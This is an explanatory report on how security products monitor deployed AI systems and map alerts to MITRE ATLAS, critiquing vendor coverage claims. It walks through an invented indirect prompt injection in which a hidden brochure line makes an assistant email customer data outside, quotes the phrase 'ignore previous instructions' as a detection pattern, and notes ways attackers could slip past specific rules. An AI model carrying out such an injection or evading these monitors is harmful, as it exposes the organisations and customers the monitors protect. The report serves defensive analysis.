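# Security Monitoring of Deployed AI Models Against MITRE ATLAS: Coverage and Limits

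## MITRE ATLAS and what a runtime monitor can see

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, maintains it with help from industry and academia. According to a MITRE fact sheet (2023), the catalogue contains adversary tactics and techniques drawn from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams, who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses.

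A runtime monitor is software that watches an AI system in use for signs of attack. It reads telemetry (recorded data such as prompts, outputs and operating-system events) and raises an alert when the data meet the conditions in a detection rule. Many security vendors label each rule or alert with the ID of an ATLAS entry and present the collected IDs as coverage. How well an ID indicates coverage depends on what the entry describes and whether the monitor receives data in which that attack leaves a trace.

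### How ATLAS is built

ATLAS is organized as a matrix. Each column is a tactic, which is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as initial access to a system or exfiltration (getting stolen data out). The column lists techniques for achieving that goal, some of which are divided into narrower sub-techniques. Each entry has an ID. For example, prompt injection against a large language model (LLM) is technique AML.T0051, and its indirect form is sub-technique AML.T0051.001.

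MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older knowledge base of attacks on ordinary computer systems, and the two share much of their structure. For example, MITRE's data file for the July 2026 release links the ATLAS reconnaissance tactic (AML.TA0002) to its ATT&CK counterpart (TA0043).

The catalogue also includes mitigations, which are security concepts or classes of technology that can stop a technique from succeeding, and case studies, which describe individual attacks. For example, the entry for sub-technique AML.T0051.000 on PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries, links to a mitigation named AI Telemetry Logging and to a case study from February 2026. In that case, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer planted a prompt injection in a web page to attack the AI agent OpenClaw. The entry classes the case as an exercise. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* calls the case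 studies "real attacks on real systems", which could wrongly suggest that criminals carried out all of them.

ATT&CK gives defenders more help with detection than ATLAS does. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release of ATT&CK contains, for company networks alone, 703 detection strategies, 1,770 analytics (more specific detection logic) and 106 data components (the kinds of telemetry a defender would need). The ATLAS data file, in the layout that MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021) repository documented as of late 2025, has top-level lists of tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies, but no list of detections. A vendor who wants to detect an ATLAS technique therefore has to choose the telemetry and write the rule without a reference design from MITRE, so two vendors can label quite different rules with the same technique number.

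Version 5.0.0 of the data, from September 2025, added a maturity level to each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the release notes for that version, define maturity as the level of evidence behind the technique's use:

- Feasible: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: a red team exercise, or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system, has shown the technique to be effective.
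- Realized: a threat actor has used the technique in a real-world incident.

A single incident is enough for a technique to be labeled "realized", so the label doesn't indicate how common an attack is or how hard it is to detect. It is still useful for interpreting a coverage figure, because a plain count gives a technique seen only in the laboratory the same weight as one that criminals already use.

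### From the 2021 launch to monthly releases

ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and others. MITRE relaunched it under its present name in June 2021, with 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). Fourteen of the tactics came from ATT&CK, so the early catalogue was largely a conventional attack framework with machine-learning techniques added.

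Version 5.0.0 contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. The main addition was a set of techniques for attacking agents, AI systems that act by calling tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. Zenity, an agent-security vendor that worked on them with MITRE, counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques in this first batch. They include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, harvesting credentials from documents it can search, and exfiltrating data through its tools. MITRE also renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation.

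In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter announced in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS had moved to a faster, monthly release schedule. CTID is MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, whose members include Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. The phase of CTID's AI work that ended with the April 2026 release produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. It also added a website filter for sorting the matrix by maturity.

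MITRE's (2026) data file for release 2026.05, dated 27 May 2026, lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques, though later monthly releases may have changed those figures. EC-Council, a certification body, gives 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. Its 170 most likely includes sub-techniques, since counting that way would give 112 for version 5.0.0. Readers of a coverage percentage therefore need to know which release it is based on and whether it counts sub-techniques. A product with detections for 50 top-level techniques would have covered 76% of the catalogue in September 2025 and 50% in May 2026, without any change to the product.

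### Attacks on AI and attacks carried out with AI

In an ATLAS technique, the AI system is the target. ATT&CK covers attacks that use AI as a tool against other targets, such as when a criminal has a chatbot write phishing emails to attack people and mail servers. SCYTHE, which sells attack-simulation software, names "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services" among the new techniques in ATT&CK version 19. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, added more AI-enabled techniques and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

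The distinction affects what a monitor can see. A phishing email written by AI never passes through the victim's own AI system, so a monitor on that system can't see it, though the company whose model wrote the email might hold the relevant prompts. One incident can also involve both kinds of attack, such as when an attacker hijacks a company's agent and then uses it against the company's other servers. MITRE calls the techniques in the two frameworks complementary, and an analyst would need both frameworks to describe such a case.

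### The main classes of attack

The usual reference for terminology is a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), which classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Hamin et al. (2026) published a draft of a new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. Six classes of attack recur in vendors' and researchers' writing about monitoring.

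Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. According to MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* entry, this text is often meant to make the model ignore part of its original instructions, and it can give the attacker a foothold for later steps. In indirect injection, which MITRE covers in its *Indirect* entry, the model reads the text from a separate channel, such as a database or a website, and the user may never notice it.

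A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards forbid. Cisco's summary of NIST's taxonomy gives the example of direct prompting that bypasses a model's defences and yields harmful output. Jailbreaks and injections overlap, and writers often merge them. For example, a slide about company chatbots by Vassilev, a NIST researcher, uses the single label "Prompt injection/Jailbreaking". A jailbreak leads the model to produce forbidden content, possibly for its own legitimate user, whereas an injection makes it serve the wrong person, possibly with output that isn't forbidden, such as a polite email.

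Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by querying it repeatedly. According to the ATLAS text reproduced by MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat data, the attacker stores the model's answers as a dataset and uses them as labels to train a separate model that mimics the original. The attacker may want the copy itself or use it to prepare adversarial inputs in private.

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misjudges it. For example, a facial recognition system might match an altered photograph to the wrong person. One ATLAS case study describes an adversarial attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that led to losses of over $77 million.

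Membership inference is an attempt to find out from a model's responses whether a particular record was in its training data. If the model was trained on one clinic's patient records, a positive answer reveals that the person in the record was a patient there.

Data poisoning means placing malicious examples in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves. An attacker needs to poison only about 0.001% of the data, according to Vassilev's slides. Most poisoning happens before deployment, so a runtime monitor can at best detect its effects.

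### Five places to watch

Conventional security tools miss much of this. SC Media's *AI application security explained* notes that a web application firewall blocks SQL injection (database commands inserted into a form field) but will not catch a prompt injection that gets a model to disclose customer data. SQL injection exploits an error in how software parses its input, whereas prompt injection exploits a model's training to follow instructions, so the firewall has no malformed input to reject. Defenders therefore need telemetry from the AI system itself, which they can collect in five main places.

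The most direct place to look for attacks is in the model's prompts and outputs, because injections and jailbreaks consist of text. What a monitor records depends on where it sits. At the chat window, it records what the user typed. Right next to the model, it records the whole input, including the operator's standing instructions and any documents the software has retrieved. A person reading this text may still miss an injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, says that an injection need not be visible to people as long as the model parses it. Records of prompts and outputs also leave out what an agent went on to do and every conversation that bypasses the monitor. Akamai's *What Is MITRE ATLAS and How Do Security Teams Use It?* reports that 89% of AI logins in companies escape corporate oversight, many of them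 through personal accounts. It adds that data-loss prevention tools on the network can read little of this traffic because it travels as ordinary encrypted web traffic. Akamai promotes controls for this problem, so the figure deserves some caution.

API usage logs describe requests without their content. An API is the interface through which other programs send requests to a model, and its log typically records the account or key, the time, the model, the size of the request and the answer, and any error. An analyst can use these records to notice an account that sends 50,000 queries in a night, which could be a sign of model extraction, but can't tell from them whether the sender is stealing the model or running a large batch job. An attacker who spreads the queries over many accounts may not produce an unusual total on any of them. Jailbreaks are almost impossible to detect from these logs,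 because a forbidden question is about as long as a permitted one.

For agents, the record of tool calls is probably the most informative. Each entry names the tool, the arguments the agent passed and, if the developer chose to log it, the result. These calls are how the model's text leads to actions such as a database query, a payment or an email to an outside address. The record doesn't show why the agent made a call, so an email to an unknown address looks the same whether the user requested it or text on a web page prompted it. It also doesn't show what happens inside the tool after the call, which is visible only if the tool keeps its own log.

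Operating-system events come from the computer that runs the AI software. ATT&CK's data components include process creation, file access and network connection creation, and conventional security products have collected such events for many years. These events are valuable once an attack goes beyond text, for example when a malicious model file starts a command shell on loading, but they do not record the conversation. A company that rents a model usually has no access to the provider's machines, so it has no such events for the model itself.

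Cloud identity and configuration logs record who or what logged in, which permissions each account used, and who changed which setting. An attacker who steals an agent's credentials or rewrites its configuration should leave a trace in them. Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI* treats the identities of AI agents as a class of asset separate from prompt and tool-call traffic. The logs' weakness is that an agent usually misuses permissions it legitimately holds. Akamai points out that whoever controls an agent with standing access to document stores or customer databases in effect controls those systems too, and that the access looks routine in the identity log.

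### One injection, five records

An invented example shows how differently one attack appears in each of the five places. Suppose a company runs an assistant with the parts that Vassilev's slides show for a typical business system: a language model, orchestration software that assembles the model's input and runs its tools, data sources such as documents and a database, and outside applications such as email.

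1. An outsider sends the company a product brochure. One line, in white type on a white background, instructs any AI system that reads it to look up the company's largest customers and email their contact details to an outside address. A clerk files the brochure in a shared folder.
2. A week later an employee asks the assistant to summarise the new supplier brochures.
3. The orchestration software retrieves the brochure and places its text, hidden line included, in the model's input.
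4. The model follows the hidden line. It calls the customer database and then the email tool.
5. The employee receives an accurate summary of the brochures.

| Place | What it would record | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | At the chat window, a harmless question and a good summary; next to the model, the hidden line as well | The effect of the email, once the tool has run |
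| API usage logs | A few model requests from a known account, somewhat longer than usual | The hidden line, the customer data and the email address |
| Agent tool calls | A query for the largest customers, then an email to an outside address | The fact that the brochure, and not the employee, prompted both calls |
| Operating-system events | On a self-hosted assistant, the usual program opening its usual connections; on a rented one, nothing | Everything that sets this request apart from others |
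| Cloud identity and configuration logs | The assistant's account reading the customer database, with permission | Any sign that the access was improper |

The cause of the attack appears only in the full model input, and the theft shows most clearly in the tool calls. Either record alone is weak evidence, because brochures contain all sorts of text and assistants with an email tool routinely send emails. The attack becomes clear when an analyst can compare the employee's request for a summary with the email that followed, which requires both logs to share a request identifier. Without one, the analyst has to match entries by time, which is slow and may be hopeless on a busy day.

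Small changes to the attack change where the evidence appears. If the hidden line had told the model to run a script, a self-hosted machine would have recorded a new process. The tool log would have contained no email if the line had told the model to put the data in its answer. The ATLAS label can vary too. The example fits MITRE's technique Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. BUBT, a university in Bangladesh, files the data leak under AML.T0024, exfiltration through the model's inference API, in a tutorial that traces a hidden instruction through an assistant stage by stage.

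### How to measure a detector

A trace in the telemetry is a precondition for detection, and the rule still has to pick it out. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, explain the standard bookkeeping for jailbreaks, and it works for any attack. A true positive (TP) is an attack that the detector flags, and a false negative (FN) is an attack that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a harmless event that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless event that it lets pass. Three measures follow:

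- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks that the detector flags.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless events that it flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that are real attacks.

Much of the literature reports the attack success rate instead of the monitor's recall. Srivastava and colleagues define this rate as the proportion of test inputs that end in a jailbroken response, so it measures how well the target model resists attacks. If a model refuses every attack and its monitor flags none of them, both the attack success rate and the monitor's recall are zero.

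Recall and the false-positive rate belong to the detector and the kind of traffic it meets. Precision depends in addition on how rare attacks are. If p is the share of events that are attacks, then

precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)).

Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and that 10 of the 100,000 requests it monitors each day are attacks. It would flag 9 of the attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests. Its precision would therefore be about 0.9%, and analysts would have to review about 111 false alerts for every real one.

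## How vendors map their alerts to ATLAS techniques

Vendors publish their ATLAS mappings in product documentation, blog posts and sometimes the source code of their detection rules. These mappings describe what a vendor claims to detect, but they seldom include recall or false-positive rates, so they can't show how many attacks the product catches. When a vendor publishes a rule, anyone can check whether its condition matches the ATLAS technique assigned to it.

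### A rule that counts requests

The security company Elastic publishes its detection rules in full. One of them, *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* (2026), is for customers of Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies rent AI models. Elastic wrote it to catch the heavy querying that precedes membership inference. The prompts and answers in such an attack would look harmless to a filter that reads the text, so the rule relies on query volume.

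The data come from CloudTrail, Amazon's log of API calls. CloudTrail records requests to Bedrock models by default, but not the text of the prompts. The rule works as follows:

1. It selects successful calls to the four Bedrock operations that send a prompt to a model.
2. It groups the calls by the identity that made them, the account and the model.
3. Every ten minutes it counts each group's calls over the past hour, and it raises an alert if there are 500 or more.
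4. It then suppresses further alerts for the same identity and account for an hour.

Five hundred calls an hour is about one every seven seconds, which is not much for business software. Elastic lists agents, chat applications, evaluation pipelines and load tests as likely false positives and warns that they "will exceed any fixed threshold", so each customer has to tune the threshold. An attacker could also easily stay under it by sending 490 queries an hour, finishing 3,000 in a little over six hours without triggering an alert. Elastic acknowledges that probing slowly or across several credentials will evade the rule.

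Elastic's rule carries the tags AML.T0024 (Exfiltration via AI Inference API) and AML.T0024.000 (Infer Training Data Membership). Elastic claims much less in the rule's description than those tags suggest. It tells analysts to treat an alert as a corroborating signal, and says that definitive detection of membership inference would require analyzing each identity's request rate and the model's responses for anomalies. The rule also carries a tag for LLMjacking (the use of stolen credentials to run models at someone else's expense), which a count of calls can't distinguish from membership inference.

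### Tags that don't match the rule

The probing rule at least measures something that the tagged attack would produce. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* (2024) has a looser connection to its tagged techniques. It raises an alert when a user makes more than five model calls without a guardrail, which is a set of content filters that a Bedrock customer can apply to a model's inputs and outputs. Elastic tags the rule with both prompt injection (AML.T0051) and jailbreak (AML.T0054).

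Elastic's rule detects repeated calls made without a guardrail and doesn't check what the prompts contain. It will flag a developer who sends six harmless test questions without a guardrail, but not an attacker whose injection gets past an active one. Repeated unfiltered calls may, as Elastic argues, mean that the user is avoiding the filters on purpose.

The code also differs from its description, which gives a one-minute window. The query in Elastic's documentation sorts calls into one-minute intervals but then totals them by user alone, so six calls by one user within the hour that the rule searches are enough to trigger it.

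Elastic labeled a newer rule, *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* (2026), more carefully. The rule looks for changes to the guardrails themselves. Elastic maps these to the ATT&CK sub-technique Disable or Modify Tools (T1562.001) and, in ATLAS, only to the tactic Defense Evasion. This mapping describes the event accurately but adds nothing to a count of ATLAS techniques, whereas the older rule's much looser labels add two.

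At least one tag is wrong. Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Model Prompt or Completion Containing Credentials* searches prompts and answers for text in the format of an access key, a private key or a GitHub or GitLab token. It is tagged "Mitre Atlas: LLM06", but ATLAS technique numbers begin with AML.T. The number almost certainly comes from OWASP's list of ten risks for LLM applications, since an Elastic article on detecting LLM misuse lists "LLM06: Sensitive Information Disclosure" among the OWASP entries. The site detection.fyi, which republishes detection rules, has copied the mistake and has a page for the tag that lists only this rule. Software that counts distinct ATLAS tags would add a nonexistent technique to Elastic's total.

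Other labels are open to argument:

- Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Attempts to use Denied Models* counts refused requests for models that a user isn't allowed to run. Its references include AML.T0015, the ATLAS technique for evading a model with adversarial data, which is a different thing from being refused access to one.
- Elastic's *Potential Azure OpenAI Model Theft* (2025) looks for unusual API calls and large data transfers. Elastic files it under AML.T0044, the technique for gaining full access to a model. Someone who copies a model through its API normally has no such access, and ATLAS places that attack under AML.T0024.
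- Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* watches for AI tools on a Mac that contact an unfamiliar internet domain. In December 2025 Elastic tagged it as exfiltration through an agent's tools (AML.T0086). A later version has AML.T0072, a command-and-control technique, while its references still link to AML.T0086. The written description did not change.

The last case is understandable, since an unusual connection could be stolen data going out or an attacker's commands coming in, and the network event alone doesn't show which. But the change moved a detection from one cell of the ATLAS matrix to another without adding any ability to detect either attack.

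### Where the tags cluster

Elastic's tags are hard to count because their format is inconsistent. Elastic published the probing rule in June 2026 with the tag T0024, but by September the tag was AML.T0024. A search for one form misses rules that still have the other. Counting is practical for one recent group, the 17 Bedrock rules in detection.fyi's listing that date from October 2026. Of these, 15 have at least one ATLAS technique number.

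| Technique | Rules | What the rules look for |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0012 | 8 | Attempts to enable models, changed access policies, and keys or agent roles used outside their normal purpose |
| AML.T0040 | 2 | Successful and refused attempts to enable a model |
| AML.T0055 | 2 | Credentials in prompts; a Bedrock key's user account calling other Amazon services |
| AML.T0081 | 2 | New agents and altered agents |
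| AML.T0098 | 2 | An agent's credentials in use elsewhere; prompts that ask for credentials |
| AML.T0010, T0029, T0034, T0053, T0054, T0057, T0059, T0070 and T0103 | 1 each | Among other things, imported models, changes to reserved computing capacity and tampering with document stores |

More than half of the tagged rules map to AML.T0012, Valid Accounts, which is the use of a legitimate login by someone who shouldn't have it. A rule that detection.fyi dates to 27 October also has this tag and flags an identity that calls Bedrock models from three or more countries. The tag is common because only two of the 17 rules analyze prompts. The rest use logs of account activity and configuration changes, which cloud security products have monitored for years.

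None of the 17 has the ATLAS ID for prompt injection. The one jailbreak tag (AML.T0054) belongs to a rule that looks for prompts asking an agent for credentials, including phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" when they accompany an attempt to extract secrets. The rule reads only the caller's prompt, so it would miss an indirect injection.

Elastic's rule set also includes the older Bedrock rules and a series for AI tools on ordinary computers. In that series, for example, Elastic maps *GenAI Process Compiling or Generating Executables* to AML.T0053 (an agent's use of tools) and *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* to AML.T0055 and AML.T0085.

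A count based on ATLAS tags can also be too low. Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock High Risk Filesystem or Execution Tool Invocation* concerns an agent's riskiest tool calls. Elastic rates it high severity but gives it no ATLAS tag.

### What leaves evidence at runtime

Some techniques have no tagged rules because a runtime monitor has no chance of seeing them. Hirschberg (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS for AI Agent Attack Detection*, sorts ATLAS techniques by where their evidence appears. Hirschberg is the chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells runtime security for cloud software. He has three groups:

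- Runtime: the attack produces behaviour that a monitor can observe while the agent is working. Examples are prompt injection, tool misuse and escape from a container (the isolated environment in which cloud software runs).
- Configuration: the evidence is in settings, such as accounts with too many permissions, exposed model files or missing barriers between networks. Tools that audit cloud settings should find these.
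- Earlier in the model's life: the attack is over before anyone deploys the model. Examples are poisoned training data, tampered model files and theft through the training pipeline. These call for scanning of model files and checks on training data.

This is a sensible way to read a coverage claim because it gives vendors an honest reason to leave parts of the matrix blank, but the boundaries between the groups are less firm than they look. Hirschberg puts supply-chain compromise (AML.T0010) in the last group, beyond the reach of a runtime monitor. However, one of the October rules on detection.fyi is mapped to that technique because it raises an alert when someone imports a model from outside. Both positions are defensible, since the rule detects the import but not whether the model is malicious.

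Hirschberg estimates that 60–70% of the techniques relevant to agents fall into the runtime group. The estimate might be about right, but nobody outside the company can check it, because he gives no method and doesn't list the techniques he considers relevant. His published table can't be the basis for the figure, since all 12 techniques in it are runtime ones. His examples for the configuration group are weaknesses, not methods of attack, and he assigns no ATLAS number to any of them. ARMO also sells a product for the runtime group, so it has an interest in that group being large.

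The most useful part of his table is the runtime signal it gives for each of the 12 techniques. For AML.T0024, the signal is an unusual volume or pattern of traffic that the monitor can trace to a particular input. Hirschberg notes that this traffic always goes to an approved destination, so a list of forbidden addresses would not help, and that detection needs a baseline of each agent's normal behaviour. Elastic maps its probing rule to the same technique, but the rule uses the fixed threshold of 500 calls instead of a baseline.

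The names in the table need checking against ATLAS. Hirschberg calls AML.T0054 "LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect", but in ATLAS AML.T0054 is LLM Jailbreak, and indirect injection is AML.T0051.001. A buyer who looked up AML.T0054 would conclude that ARMO had mapped jailbreaks, but the row describes untrusted text entering an agent's retrieved context, and the table has no other entry for jailbreaks.

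He also lists "ML Attack Staging" among the techniques whose evidence comes before runtime. MITRE's data file lists it as a tactic, under the name AI Attack Staging. The error is mostly harmless, but counting a tactic as a technique would distort any percentage.

### Labels at the level of tactics

Expel, which monitors its customers' systems for attacks, puts ATLAS labels next to the ATT&CK labels its analysts already use. *Mapping AI detections to MITRE ATLAS* (Crone, 2026) gives two rules for choosing the ATLAS labels. Each detection gets one primary technique, and the label describes the observed behaviour, not the intent an analyst suspects.

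The second rule is a good one, but some of Elastic's tags would fail it. In the guardrail case, Elastic observes a series of unfiltered calls and suspects that the intent is prompt injection. In the probing case, it observes a large number of requests, and membership inference is one possible reason for them.

Crone's worked example resembles the brochure attack described earlier, but the hidden text tells Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to search internal systems for credentials and summarise what it finds. Expel's detection looks for instructions that the user never typed, followed by a tool call unrelated to the user's request. It then applies the labels indirect prompt injection and tool misuse, in that order.

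The monitor could observe the activity these labels describe because Expel's integration with Claude, which was in early access when Crone wrote, collects prompt content and tool use as well as login and administrative records. Crone gives no ATLAS numbers for the example, and "tool misuse" isn't an ATLAS name; the nearest is probably AI Agent Tool Invocation. She also doesn't explain how using two labels fits with the rule of one primary technique.

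Expel claims coverage of 13 of the 16 ATLAS tactics, or 81%. Crone doesn't say how many techniques Expel detects within each tactic, so a tactic with one detection could count as much as a tactic with twenty. The 81% therefore can't be compared with a percentage of techniques.

The three tactics that Expel leaves out are Reconnaissance, Resource Development and AI Attack Staging. Crone argues that attackers do this work on their own machines, so no product that watches the victim's environment could see it. That is broadly right, but MITRE's descriptions are less absolute:

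- They say that only some staging techniques can take place offline.
- They include active as well as passive information-gathering under Reconnaissance.
- For the technique Acquire Public AI Artifacts, they note that the victim may host the files itself and so have some record of who accessed them.

Microsoft has an alert for people who question a company's chatbot about its instructions and capabilities, and labels that alert Reconnaissance.

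An open-source detection library, docs.rs' *atlas-detect 0.1.0*, has a rule for a technique that it can't observe. The library is advertised as detecting more than 90 AI attack techniques by matching patterns in text. Its rule for AML.T0000 is named "Active Scanning" and matches phrases such as "scan the model" or "map the API". In ATLAS, AML.T0000 is Search Open Technical Databases, in which an attacker reads published research to learn how a company uses AI. The rule can't detect that research, but it would flag a developer who asks for help mapping an API.

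Microsoft's documentation uses no ATLAS numbers. *Alerts for AI services* lists 29 alerts, 17 for AI applications and 12 for agents, and all the agent alerts are still in preview. Each alert has a field called "MITRE tactics". *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (anas_hadidi, 2025), a post on Microsoft's community blog, describes the mapping as an alignment with ATT&CK.

Microsoft has alerts for some of what ATLAS describes, including jailbreaks, invisible instructions hidden in text (ASCII smuggling) and unusual tool calls. These alerts don't cite ATLAS technique numbers, so a buyer who scored products by those numbers would give Microsoft zero.

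Some of these attacks fit ATT&CK's tactics poorly. Microsoft places a jailbreak under Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion, although a jailbroken chatbot may only produce forbidden text, without giving anyone new permissions. For the ASCII smuggling alert, the documentation lists high severity and the tactic Impact, while anas_hadidi's blog post lists medium severity and the tactics Execution, Reconnaissance and Initial Access. The post lists the same values for the preceding alert, so this may be a copying error, or Microsoft may have changed the labels since.

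Both companies also have rules for heavy traffic but interpret it differently. Elastic labels it as possible membership inference, under Exfiltration. Microsoft labels an unusual volume of requests as Impact, treating it as a "wallet attack", an attempt to run up the victim's bill. Microsoft's alert list does not mention model extraction or membership inference. An attacker who copied a model through its API might well set off the wallet alert, and the analyst would start with the wrong explanation.

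### The case for tagging, and what a tag leaves out

Vendors have good reasons to tag their alerts with ATLAS techniques. Hirschberg argues that an ATLAS number lets security teams, auditors and buyers refer to the same attack without ambiguity. This is true as long as everyone uses the numbers correctly, and his own entry for AML.T0054 shows how easily they can be misused. Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic Advances LLM Security with Standardized Fields and Integrations* argues that one rule can work on logs from different model providers if the logs use the same field names.

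Crone argues mainly that the mapping saves time, because an analyst who sees an unfamiliar kind of alert can look up its technique, read about neighbouring ones and learn what to search for next in about a minute. She reports no measurements, but the claim is plausible when the label is correct. A loose label could slow the analyst down. An analyst who gets a prompt injection alert from the guardrail rule may start searching for malicious prompts instead of finding out why the calls had no guardrail.

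The strongest argument for tagging alerts is probably that tags make gaps in coverage visible. A customer who reads that Expel covers no Reconnaissance techniques can ask what else might cover them. Hirschberg recommends naming a responsible team or tool for every technique, including those a runtime monitor can't detect, which gives an auditor something specific to check.

A rule's ATLAS tag doesn't measure protection, because it doesn't show whether the logs the rule needs exist. A coverage chart built from tags would look the same if logging were turned off. Elastic's guardrail and credential rules, for example, both depend on Bedrock's model invocation logging, which a customer has to configure. One of the October rules on detection.fyi detects when someone turns off or redirects that logging. Its description warns that doing so can disable every rule that relies on those logs.

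The mapping also doesn't show which versions of an attack a rule can catch. Elastic's rule for unusual domains ignores a long list of familiar domains to reduce false alarms, including every address under amazonaws.com and github.io. An attacker who sends stolen data to rented storage on Amazon would probably not trigger it. The guardrail-deletion rule similarly skips any change made through Terraform, a common tool for managing cloud settings. Elastic recognises Terraform by the software name in the request, which an attacker can fake.

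A tag also doesn't indicate how many false alarms to expect. Elastic gives its rules a separate noise rating, but the rating is "Unknown" for 10 of the 17 October rules on detection.fyi, so customers will have to find out for themselves how noisy those rules are.

A vendor can also apply a tag without running the attack. In the procedure Hirschberg recommends for a coverage report, a company marks a technique as covered if it can name the source of the signal and has the necessary monitoring switched on. A company that can do this for all 12 techniques in his table may then claim the whole runtime group, although he calls the 12 representative and tells readers to take the rest from ATLAS as needed. He suggests that a red team could use the table as a test plan, carrying out each technique and checking whether the predicted alert appears. That would be much better evidence, but his procedure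 doesn't require it.

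## Audits of what a coverage claim means

Nobody appears to have published an audit that compares ATLAS tags across vendors. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, MITRE's research centre for defenders, lists several studies of ATT&CK tags on its *Blog Posts* page but none of ATLAS tags. Such an audit would require several vendors to publish their ATLAS-tagged rules, as Elastic does.

The closest evidence comes from ATT&CK, which vendors have used for much longer than ATLAS. This evidence should apply fairly well to ATLAS, because ATLAS copies ATT&CK's structure and vendors attach both kinds of tag in the same way.

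### From half the techniques to a quarter

*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined the tagged rules of three commercial products that detect attacks on laptops and servers. It compared October 2022 snapshots of the rule sets with version 11 of ATT&CK, which had 191 techniques for company networks.

| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
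|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged rules | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Techniques with at least one rule | 105 (55%) | 100 (52%) | 92 (48%) |
| Coverage without low-risk rules | No risk scores | 43% | 42% |
| Coverage without low- and medium-risk rules | No risk scores | 25% | 26% |

Splunk and Elastic give each rule a risk score, which combines the likelihood that an alert is a real attack with the damage the attack could do. When Virkud and colleagues kept only the high-risk rules, coverage in both products fell by about half, to 25–26%. Carbon Black has no risk scores but does rate severity, which is the potential damage alone. Its coverage by high-severity rules was still 46%.

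The vendors' developers assign these scores, so the size of the drop partly reflects how each company grades its rules. The drop still matters to a buyer, because analysts usually deal with high-risk alerts first, and a low-risk rule turns a cell of the matrix green even if nobody has time to read its alerts.

The number of rules behind a covered technique also varies widely. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, in which attackers run malicious code through trusted system programs. In each product, 10–13% of techniques had only one rule. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) lists the number of rules per technique in Elastic's and Splunk's sets and two public collections. The number of rules is still a poor guide to protection, since ten rules might look for ten variants of the same command.

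### Why some techniques have no rule

None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the 191 techniques (28%). Three of the researchers read MITRE's description of each one, along with its advice on detection, and agreed on the likely reasons for the gap. Some techniques had more than one. The paper groups the main reasons under three headings:

- **Ineffective detection.** For 21 techniques, the available detection methods work badly, and for 14 of these MITRE's own text warns of the problem. In Execution Guardrails (T1480), for example, malware checks that it is on the intended victim's machine before it acts. A monitor could look for programs that gather information about the system, but many harmless programs do that too.
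- **Unsuitable targets.** Thirteen techniques target infrastructure other than the laptops and servers these products watch, and eight take place on third-party sites. An attacker who studies a company's staff on social media leaves nothing on the company's computers.
- **Dependence on the customer.** Nine techniques depend on which applications and services a customer runs. Stealing an application's access token (T1528) is an example. A vendor that writes one rule for all its customers doesn't have this information.

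The remaining reasons included vague detection advice, attacks through hardware or removable media, and attacks that a monitor can detect only by linking a chain of events. The researchers found no explanation for two techniques.

These findings explain why a vendor shouldn't aim for 100% coverage. It could write rules for many of the 53 techniques and advertise a higher figure, but the extra rules would often produce false alarms. AI monitors have the same problems. Elastic's rule for heavy querying needs a different threshold for each customer, and a company can't see an attacker reading its published research.

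The vendors also tended to concentrate on the same techniques. Virkud and colleagues ranked the techniques by their share of each product's rules and compared the rankings. The correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Sigma, a large public collection of rules, covered 79% of techniques, but its rules were concentrated on techniques similar to those the vendors emphasized.

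### One command, two tactics

Coverage percentages rely on vendors giving the same activity the same tag. To test whether they do, Virkud and colleagues searched the rule descriptions for named threats, such as malware families, hacking groups or software flaws, and found 37 that appeared in at least two products' rules.

For 19 of the 37 threats, no two products shared a technique tag. Only one threat had identical tags in every product that named it. Across all 37 threats, the products agreed on 37 of 296 tags (12.5%). For the nine threats that all three products named, all three agreed on 4 of 141 tags (2.8%).

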